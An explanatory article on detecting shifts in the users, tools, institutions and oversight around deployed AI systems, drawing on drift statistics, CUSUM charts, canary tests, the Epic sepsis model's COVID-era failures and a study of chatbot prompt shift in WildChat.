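# Detecting Changes in the Users, Tools and Institutions Around a Deployed AI System

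## What a deployment context is and how it can change

An AI system is deployed once people use it for real work. Its developers test it beforehand, and every test relies on assumptions about who will use the system, what they will ask, which other software it will call and who will check its output. The deployment context is the users, tasks, institutions and human oversight around the system. It can change after release, often slowly and often without anyone telling the developers. Methods for detecting these changes come from statistics, software engineering and accident reporting.

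Suppose an online shop that sells mostly clothes puts a support chatbot on its website in January. The chatbot answers questions about orders and can call a refund tool, a program that opens a refund request for staff to approve. Six people review its refund decisions. Over the year, the shop's electronics sales grow quickly, and new kinds of customers arrive with harder questions. In June, the payment company updates the refund tool to pay out sums under £50 immediately instead of opening a request. By autumn, four of the six reviewers have moved to other work, and the remaining two read one decision in twenty. Nobody has changed the model, and in December the chatbot still has the same name and version number.

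A compact notation helps to keep these changes apart. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. S is the scaffolding, meaning the software around the model: the system prompt (its standing instructions), memory, retrieval of documents, interface and tools. C is the deployment context. In the shop, the new customers and the thinner reviewing both alter C, while the new refund tool alters S. The notation supports the argument in the paper's title, that tests of M alone cannot establish how a deployed system is aligned.

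Nobody can compute f, so the formula is best read as a way to keep track of what behaviour depends on. A model can also answer the same message differently on two occasions, so B is a distribution of behaviours rather than a single one. The three arguments are not independent. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to a system's earlier responses. If customers learn in spring that a certain phrase gets a refund, the messages they send in December depend partly on the chatbot's past behaviour.

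Many organisations rent a model from a provider and refer to it by a name, so they may only be assuming that the model has not changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the model behind the name stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model. An audit from before the change then describes a system that no longer exists, and the audit result does not show this. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that prompt templates and document collections can also alter a product's behaviour while its own code stays the same.

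### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians describe changes in the deployment context through the data that reach the system. Let X be an input, such as a customer's message, and Y the correct output, such as "approve" or "refuse". Distribution shift means that the joint distribution P(X, Y) in live use differs from the one in testing. Since P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y), we can sort shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) does.

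Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the correct answer to each input stays the same. Suppose the chatbot decides 95% of clothing requests and 70% of electronics requests correctly. When clothing makes up 80% of requests and electronics the rest, its overall accuracy is 90%. When electronics grows to 70% of requests, its overall accuracy falls to 77.5%, even though its accuracy on each kind of request has not changed.

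Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, P(Y), while cases of each kind look the same as before. Suppose fraudulent claims rise from 1% of the total in January to 5% in December, and a filter flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones in both months. Per 1,000 claims, the filter misses one fraudulent claim in January and five in December. A flagged claim is also more likely to be fraudulent in December, when 45 of every 140 flagged claims are fraudulent, than in January, when 9 of every 108 are.

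Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Suppose a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. Customers write the same messages as before, but the correct answer changes from "approve" to "refuse" for the 20% of requests that arrive between day 15 and day 30. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time before the change is now right 77% of the time if it still applies the old rule.

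Many researchers use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, but others reserve it for changes in P(Y|X). The distinction matters because a change in the inputs is visible in the inputs themselves, whereas detecting a change in P(Y|X) alone requires comparing the system's answers with correct ones. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) planted artificial changes at known points in seven real data streams and compared 14 detectors. One of these, ABCD(X), monitors only the inputs. Its average rank was 1.0, the best possible, when the researchers abruptly scrambled the order of the input features, but 13.1 when they relabelled one class and left the inputs unchanged.

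Correct answers are scarce, and even with them the kinds of shift are easy to confuse. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing medical systems for label shift first and, only if there is none, testing the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes for concept shift.

Two of the three changes in the shop fit badly into this scheme. The refund tool now pays out at once, which makes a wrong decision more serious but doesn't change the messages or the correct decisions. The loss of four reviewers also leaves P(X, Y) unchanged. Xie similarly points out that drift in language model systems can arise in the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback or the refusal policy, as well as in the prompts. Xie proposes computing a score for each completed interaction, such as whether a human had to correct it, and monitoring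 that score over time. This allows a monitor to detect more kinds of change, provided that somebody thought of the right score beforehand.

### Why slow changes are harder to notice

An abrupt change replaces one distribution with another at a single moment. In a gradual change, the two coexist for a while as the new one takes a growing share. In an incremental change, a single distribution shifts slowly from one state to another. Cerqueira and colleagues found that most of their detectors scored worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones, even though the deadline for an alarm ran from the end of the transition, which gave detectors more time on gradual changes. The experiments also supplied correct labels immediately after each prediction and left out incremental change, so slow change is probably even harder to detect in real use.

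Slow changes are hard to detect early, partly because the data has barely shifted. All data streams fluctuate, and it takes many observations to distinguish a small shift from that fluctuation. An alarm needs a threshold that sets how much evidence is enough to trigger it.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the choice of alarm threshold with a simulated stream. Its first 500 observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After that the mean is 0.1, a shift too small to see by eye. The detector, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total. Each observation adds the logarithm of how much more likely it is under the changed distribution than under the original one, and the total resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The total therefore stays near zero before the change and tends to climb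 afterwards. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change, a delay of two months at one observation a day. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change much sooner, but it would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112.

The trade-off has a mathematical limit. Let γ be the average number of observations between false alarms, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution after the change differs from the one before. When false alarms are rare, the shortest detection delay that any method can achieve is about

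ln γ / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) offers the intuition that each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and the detector needs ln γ units before it can raise an alarm. For a normally distributed score, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. If the shop tolerates one false alarm per 100,000 conversations, the delay is about 23 conversations for a shift of one standard deviation and about 92 for a shift of half that size. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five conversations to the first figure. So when the shift is large, reducing false alarms adds fairly little delay, and the size of the shift matters far more. In a slow change, D starts near zero, so the early observations supply almost no evidence.

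Choosing a baseline is a separate problem. A monitor that compares this week with last week will miss a slow change, because each week differs little from the one before. A monitor that always compares with January will eventually detect the change, but it will also register every harmless change since then, which makes harmful ones harder to distinguish. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on quantum cryptography, uses both a moving and a fixed baseline, so that comparison with the fixed one can reveal attacks that build up too slowly to show against the moving one.

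### Drift detection, canary tests and incident reports

Drift detection is statistical monitoring that raises an alarm when live data depart from a reference sample. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) divides the usual procedure into four stages. The detector collects a reference window and a recent window of data, summarises each (with a histogram, say), computes a distance between the summaries, and converts that distance to a standard scale such as a p-value. In the shop, this could mean comparing the topics of last week's messages with those of January. The main advantage of the method is that it observes real traffic. It needs a trustworthy reference period, enough traffic to distinguish a real change from chance variation and, for concept shift, correct answers. An alarm shows only that something has changed, so a person still has to work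 out whether the change is harmful.

A canary evaluation is a fixed set of test inputs that an operator reruns on the live system on a schedule. *PRISM* (2026), a tool for companies' chatbots, reruns its full test suite every day against the prompt in use and treats any newly failing test as drift. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly probes of 189 endpoints, the network addresses at which providers serve particular models. Because the inputs stay the same, a change in the answers points to M or S. The operator needs access to the live system, a record of earlier answers and some allowance for randomness. With fixed inputs, however, the shop could rerun its January questions all year without learning that its customers now ask about laptops, and it would discover the new refund tool only if a test actually called it.

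A canary release tests a change that the operator is about to make, using real users, whereas a canary evaluation uses stored inputs to look for changes that nobody announced. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, defines a canary release as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change together with an evaluation of it. A small share of users gets the new version, the rest serve as a control group, and engineers compare the two. If a faulty version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1% instead of 20%. Stricter limits on acceptable behaviour catch more bad versions but also reject more good ones. A canary release is poor at detecting change in C, because when the customers change, they change in both groups, and the comparison largely cancels the effect.

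An incident report is a record of a harmful or unexpected event that someone sends to a developer, a regulator or a public database. For example, an accountant at the shop might report that one customer received eleven refunds in a week. Because a report starts from an outcome, the investigation can lead to any part of the system, including the reviewers' workload, which neither topic monitoring nor a canary evaluation would detect. However, a report comes only after the damage has happened, and only if someone notices the harm, connects it with the AI system, and has both somewhere to send the report and a reason to send it. Reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate unless someone knows how many conversations went well.

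### NIST's survey of monitoring

The broadest survey of how practitioners monitor deployed systems is NIST AI 800-4, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, started from 23 papers and a draft list of categories. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside specialists and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (They put the total at over 250, although these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers. The result was six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question:

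- **Functionality:** does the system continue to work as intended?
- **Operational:** does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality?
- **Security:** is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing?

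Rao and colleagues' main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms for this work are still "nascent". Under functionality, they list drift detection as a separate barrier, along with missing baselines and a lack of trustworthy correct answers to check against. One participant asked how to detect when a model becomes stale. Each public incident database applies its own criteria, no central body collects reports, and organisations have little incentive to file them. Participants thought the field relied too heavily on incidents that reached the news. Some harms may also be too thinly spread for any one person to notice and report.

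This evidence consists of what practitioners said and wrote up to mid-2025, and NIST did not test any monitoring method. Newer work gives little reason to think the conclusion is out of date, at least for drift detection. A year later, Cerqueira and colleagues found that researchers still lacked a common way to evaluate their drift detectors.

The six categories also cover the shop's three changes unevenly. A new kind of customer belongs under human factors, and an altered refund tool under functionality. The departing reviewers are harder to place, because the gaps NIST lists under human factors mostly concern who users are, what they intend and how they behave. Human reviewers appear mainly in the passages on scale and cost, as people who may not keep up with a fast system and whose time is expensive.

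## Hospital sepsis alerts when the patients changed

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a severe and often deadly reaction to infection. The model comes with the medical records software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals across the United States. By then, the model was applying the same formula to a different population of patients.

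Epic released the model in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that weighs facts from a patient's record, including whether doctors have ordered antibiotics. It produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and Michigan's hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6.

The alerts were poor even before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

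Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis, identifying it from billing codes and dating its onset to when a clinician intervened. A drift detector with 2019 as its reference period would have used this poor performance as its baseline.

The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had complained that there were too many to handle. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blamed a mismatch between the data used to build the model and the hospital's current patients. One of them chaired the committee that decided to pause the alerts. They wrote that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.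 This would be a concept shift, because the same temperature reading would now indicate a different likelihood of bacterial sepsis.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts in four health systems and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that date to three weeks after it, the hospitals' combined number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

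Cancelled operations can explain part of that rise without any fault in the model, because they kept many healthier people out of the hospitals. Having fewer healthy patients raises the percentage of patients with alerts, but it doesn't add alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining patients would have produced the same 953 alerts a day, or 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect higher scores among the patients who were there, either because they were sicker or because the model mistook COVID-19 for sepsis.

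Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct, so the count cannot be used to separate these two explanations. They note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time. Sicker patients may also make the model less accurate. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

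Michigan later resumed the alerts, and in November 2024 it moved them to a second version of the model, which Epic had released in 2022. This version combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so one hospital cannot simply copy another's setting. All four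 health systems had also retrained the model locally, so they were running different models under the same name.

### The CUSUM chart

Michigan learned of the problem from its nurses. A statistical monitor could have tracked the alert counts instead, and a common choice for this is a CUSUM chart, the kind of running total that Xie and colleagues simulated. In the textbook form, z_t is the reading at time t, expressed as the number of standard deviations above its normal average, and the total, which starts at zero, is:

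S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The chart raises an alarm when S_t > h. It subtracts a fixed allowance, k, from every reading so that ordinary fluctuations do not accumulate.

The simulated version differs only in scale. For normally distributed readings and a shift of δ standard deviations, the logarithm it adds equals δ(z − δ/2). Dividing by δ gives z − k, with k = δ/2. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that this k gives the shortest average delay for a shift of that size among charts with the same false alarm rate. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* adds a second sum, with −z_t in place of z_t, to catch falls as well as rises.

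A common setting is k = 0.5 and h = 5, which is meant to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Standard tables give the average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. The last column of the table shows a simpler chart that raises an alarm when any single reading is more than three standard deviations from the average.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Two-sided CUSUM | Single-reading chart |
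|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 82 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |

After a shift of one standard deviation, each reading adds 1 on average and the chart subtracts 0.5, so the sum rises by about 0.5 with each reading and takes about ten readings to reach the threshold of 5. After a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the average step is −0.25, so the sum keeps falling back to zero and crosses the threshold only when several high readings come close together by chance. With one reading a day, the chart takes about ten days to detect the larger shift and about 20 weeks to detect the smaller one, and it gives a false alarm roughly every 15 months.

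These figures are averages under ideal conditions. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, warns that its run-length tables assume that the shift is present from the first reading and that the normal average and standard deviation are known exactly. Hospitals rarely meet either condition. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, add that many control charts come from manufacturing, where the data are much more uniform.

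The weekly totals from the 24 hospitals allow a rough trial. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. Starting the upper sum at zero in the week of the first case gives:

| Days after first case | Patients with an alert | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 9.4% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 7–13 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 3.4 |
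| 14–20 | 15.2% | 14.3 | 17.2 |

The alarm comes at the end of the third week. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth, so the chart would have signaled the change at most a week before the pause, and nurses had also complained before the pause. Daily readings might have triggered the alarm sooner, though a single hospital's figures would have been noisier than the pooled ones. The eight-week baseline is also short. Still, the change was so large by the third week that almost any monitor would have detected it.

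### How a refreshed reference hides slow drift

Many changes in hospitals take years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model built on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. The results imply one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients in the later period. Spread over nine years, the increase in false alarms is less than one per 100 patients each year, which nurses are unlikely to notice.

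A CUSUM chart can detect a drift like this if its reference stays fixed. For example, if the weekly share of patients with an alert rises by 0.025 standard deviations a week, or 1.3 a year, with no chance fluctuations, the readings stay within the allowance of 0.5 for the first 20 weeks and the sum remains at zero. The sum then grows by 0.025 in week 21, 0.05 in week 22, 0.075 in week 23, and so on. It reaches 5.25 in week 40, which triggers the alarm.

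Now suppose that every four weeks the hospital replaces the reference with the four weeks that have just ended. Each reading is on average only 0.1 standard deviations above the reference, which is four weeks' drift, and this gap stays the same however long the drift continues. The average step is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the sum would never leave zero or trigger an alarm without chance fluctuations. When these are included, a standard approximation puts the average wait for an alarm at about 350 weeks, not much shorter than the 465 weeks between false alarms when nothing changes. By then the share would have drifted by almost nine standard deviations.

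Hospitals have good reasons to refresh a reference. Flu seasons change the patient mix temporarily, and a new ward can change it permanently. Keeping the original reference as well, as Q-TRACE does, would require only a second chart.

### Late labels and treated patients

A chart of alert counts can use the same day's data, but a chart of accuracy must wait until the hospital knows which patients had sepsis or died. If a model predicts death within 30 days, an accuracy chart that needs ten daily readings to detect a shift will raise an alarm about 40 days after the shift begins. Feng and colleagues suggest also scoring such a model against an earlier outcome, such as survival to day five. That would cut the wait to about 15 days but could miss a fault that affects only later deaths.

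Even with complete records, it can be unclear which visits should be labeled as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored the second version of Epic's model against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition, and the share of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. A hospital that switched definitions would see the model's measured accuracy rise or fall that day, even if the model and the patients stayed the same.

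Treatment causes a harder problem, because when doctors prevent a complication, a correct alert looks like a false alarm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will develop a dangerous complication without treatment. A model raises alerts for 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, so it catches 60% of the cases and 30% of its alerts are correct. If doctors act on the alerts and prevent the complication in 30 of the 60 patients, the records will show 70 cases, 30 of them with an alert. The model will appear to have caught only 43% of the cases, and only 15% of its alerts will look correct. Its predictions are as good as before, but its measured performance falls as doctors prevent more of the complications it warns about.

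Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose true performance stayed constant. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of cases caught was off by about 40% in relative terms, and the measured share of correct alerts by about 65%. They propose a correction:

P(D⁰|A) = P(D|A) − CE / P(A)

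Here A is an alert, D is the outcome in the records, and D⁰ is the outcome that would have occurred without the model. CE is the change the model causes in the overall outcome rate. In the example, the rate falls from 10% to 7%, so CE is −0.03. Alerts go to 20% of patients, and the formula gives 0.15 + 0.03/0.20 = 0.30, the true value.

CE is hard to estimate because nobody observes what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment and from how much more often doctors treat patients after the model arrives. This works only if the records contain every important reason why some patients get treatment and others do not, which nobody can verify. A hospital could avoid this problem by hiding alerts for a random group of patients, but that may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues also note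 that an existing CUSUM method for this setting becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more, which is when the bias is largest.

Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of the original Epic model in 77,000 adults. The model's AUROC was 0.87 using predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on tests and drugs that doctors ordered when they already suspected sepsis.

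The labels can carry the same bias. One common definition counts an infection only if doctors have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts these orders can help create a sepsis case that is then counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their test of the second version. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. But the original model had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so those historical levels may contain some of the same bias.

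### Looking for harmful shifts in hospital records

Because labels arrive late and depend partly on treatment, some researchers look for harmful shifts without using them. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards in seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. They trained a neural network on 91 features, such as laboratory results, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

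Their detector compares the risks that a trained classifier predicts for new patients with those it predicts for a reference group. For continuous monitoring, they simulated repeating the test daily on the latest 14 days of patients. Separately, they used the actual deaths to find out which shifts had made the predictions worse.

The detector found shifts between age groups, between patients from nursing homes and others, and between academic and community hospitals. It also found a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. After those changes, the mortality model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. But the detector found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive version of the troponin blood test for heart damage. Finlayson and colleagues list this upgrade among the changes that can upset a clinical model, but it may make little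 difference to a particular model's predictions.

A comparison over the whole COVID-19 pandemic period showed no shift, but the 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. The shift was presumably too brief to show up in the longer comparison. With either window, the detector would have missed a pure concept shift, such as patients with the same test results becoming more likely to die.

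Subasri and colleagues also tried retraining the model whenever the detector raised an alarm, which worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. They report that this raised AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 over a model that was never updated, which is hard to believe. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the old model would have scored 0.56 at best, close to guessing, yet the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main disease groups they report. The improvement itself is more credible than its reported size. They also ran these tests on old records, so the results do not show how hospital staff would respond to the alarms.

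Shifts in the mix of patient groups can lower a model's accuracy, as the growth in electronics requests did for the shop chatbot. These shifts are particularly hard to detect. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out that often nobody has measured or identified the characteristic that separates the groups, in which case a monitor cannot track them directly.

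One way to avoid the treatment problem is to run a model without showing its scores to anyone. Dutta and colleagues did this with the second version of Epic's model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. They calculated its weekly accuracy and detected no drift. This is good evidence against a large, sudden change during those 24 weeks, but a slow one could easily have gone undetected. At the pace of the intensive-care example, false alarms would have risen by less than one per 200 patients in that time.

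## How chatbot users' prompts shift over time and between groups

Changes in chatbot prompts, the messages that users type, are harder to track than the weekly share of hospital patients with an alert, because prompts are free text and no single number captures how they are changing. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured both how prompts change and how that change affects language models. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. These users shared their conversations in exchange for free access, which makes WildChat a rare stand-in for the private traffic of commercial chatbots.

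Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and reply of 479,000 English conversations and divided them by time, user group and region. They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. They treated each scrambled IP address as one user and grouped users by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent a day. They also chose nine regions with enough data, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. They then paired earlier periods with later ones, and groups or regions with each other, to get 192 settings: 64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for regions.

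In each setting, the researchers compared two copies of the same model. They fine-tuned (further trained) one on conversations from an old population, such as early users who wrote little, and the other, the "oracle", on conversations from the new population, such as late users who wrote a lot. Both copies then answered the same 100 fresh prompts from the new population, and OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 fine-tuned models.

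On average, the copy trained on the old population lost 73% of the comparisons. The table also gives MAUVE, a similarity score that is 1 for two identical collections of text and approaches 0 as they diverge.

| Difference between old and new prompts | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
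| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – | – |

(The paper also gives the loss rate for user groups as 88%, and its published rates add up to slightly less than 100%.)

Time had a modest effect. Excluding ties, the older copy lost 54% of comparisons. It did worse as the time gap grew. On prompts from month 7, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons, won 30% and tied the rest. But the oracle it was compared with was trained on months 0 to 7, so about half of the oracle's conversations came from the same months as the older model's. The oracles for user groups and regions were trained only on the new population, so the loss rates don't establish that a change of users hurts performance more than the passage of time.

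The results for user groups are surprisingly lopsided, given that each comparison is between two copies of one model that differ only in which 10,000 conversations they were trained on. Better data in some groups cannot explain this, because each group served as both the old and the new population, and a model with better data would have won many of its comparisons elsewhere. Repeated prompts may be part of the cause. In a sample of prompts, Seegmiller and Preum found high-volume users sending the same template repeatedly with small variations. They had removed exact duplicates but not near-copies, so an oracle may have been trained on prompts almost identical to those in its test. The study lacks a useful control, which would be to compare the oracle with a second model trained on a fresh sample from the same group. That model should win about as often as it loses.

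A loss also means only that GPT-4o picked the oracle's answer as the better one. Both answers may have been good, or both poor. GPT-4o was instructed to ignore the order and length of the answers, but it may not have done so. The models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and they learned to follow instructions from as few as 5,000 conversations with one population. A commercial chatbot is usually much larger and learns from more varied data, so it would probably lose less. The comparisons measured how well a model follows instructions in English and did not test alignment, such as whether it flatters its users or helps with a dangerous request.

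### Comparing two bodies of text

A program can compare January's messages with December's by turning each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. A two-sample test then checks whether the two months' embeddings differ more than they would by chance.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, base their test on the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. If x and x′ are two random January messages, and y and y′ two random December messages, then

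MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average. The first two terms are the average similarity within each month, and the last is twice the average similarity between months. With a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose an embedding reduces each message to one number (real ones use a thousand or more). Four January messages land at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four December messages at 5, 6, 7 and 8. A common kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2), which gives 0.61 for points one unit apart, 0.14 for two and 0.01 for three. The average similarity is 0.350 within each month and 0.057 between them, so MMD² = 0.350 + 0.350 − 0.114 = 0.586. To test whether chance could produce this value, we can divide the eight messages into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways. The real division gives the highest MMD². The probability of that happening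 by chance is 1 in 35, or about 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. With thousands of messages, a program tries a random selection of regroupings instead.

A second method trains a classifier to distinguish one month's messages from the other's. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label one sample 0 and the other 1, train on part of the data and measure accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its accuracy on n held-out messages is roughly normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 400 held-out messages, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so any accuracy above about 54% triggers an alarm at the 5% level.

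*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that a classifier test is equivalent to an MMD test with a particular kernel. The classifier's advantage is that it learns which differences matter, and a person can then read the messages it most confidently assigned to December. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to distinguish conference papers on different research topics, using 138 to 394 held-out papers. Their neural network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of topics, while the full MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials.

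MAUVE produces a score rather than an alarm. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it to compare machine-written text with human text. The program sorts the embeddings from both collections into shared clusters and counts how much of each collection falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q. The program then blends them in every proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P and of Q from each blend. Each blend becomes one point on a curve, with coordinates

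(exp(−c·KL(Q|R)), exp(−c·KL(P|R)))

where c is a scaling constant, and MAUVE is the area under that curve.

Prompts from different regions may have had more in common than LENS's MAUVE score of 0.05 suggests, because smaller differences can also produce a score that low. LENS embeds each prompt by averaging over all its words. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) found in *SOL* that, with averaged embeddings, the score was already close to zero after they inserted meaningless tokens into text at a rate of 10%, and that it could no longer distinguish moderate damage from severe. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that smaller samples inflate the score, so scores from different studies are comparable only if the samples were the same size. LENS's finding that the largest shift was between regions is more trustworthy than the figure of 0.05, because LENS used 1,000 prompts on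 each side throughout and its three other measures gave the same result. Some of that shift may come from language, since one of the Paris prompts in the supposedly English data is in French.

### Why detecting a shift is not detecting harm

A shift is harmless if the system handles the new inputs as well as the old ones. In LENS, later prompts tended to be longer, with more instructions about formatting. A test would detect that change whether or not the answers got worse. Large samples make alarms over harmless shifts more likely, because tests can then detect differences too small to matter. With 40,000 held-out messages, a classifier accuracy of 50.5% is enough to trigger an alarm at the 5% level.

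One reason a test can miss a harmful shift is that the messages involved are rare. Suppose that messages about overheating batteries rise from 1% of the shop's traffic to 2%, and nothing else changes. Even a perfect classifier could tell the months apart only 50.5% of the time, because 99% of the traffic is the same. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test with 400 held-out messages would have a 7% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% if nothing had changed. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 62,000 held-out messages. A person who searched for "battery" would notice the rise much sooner, but would have to think to look for it.

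The embedding can also hide a change. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) proves that turning text into embeddings can shrink the measured divergence between two collections but never enlarge it. If an embedding places "refund £40" and "refund £400" at the same point, no test on the embeddings can tell them apart. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that a two-sample test can give different results for different representations of the same data.

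Concept shift, such as the shop's shorter return period, is harder to detect because users' messages may not change at all. In that case, a test that compares only messages would miss the shift, however large the sample.

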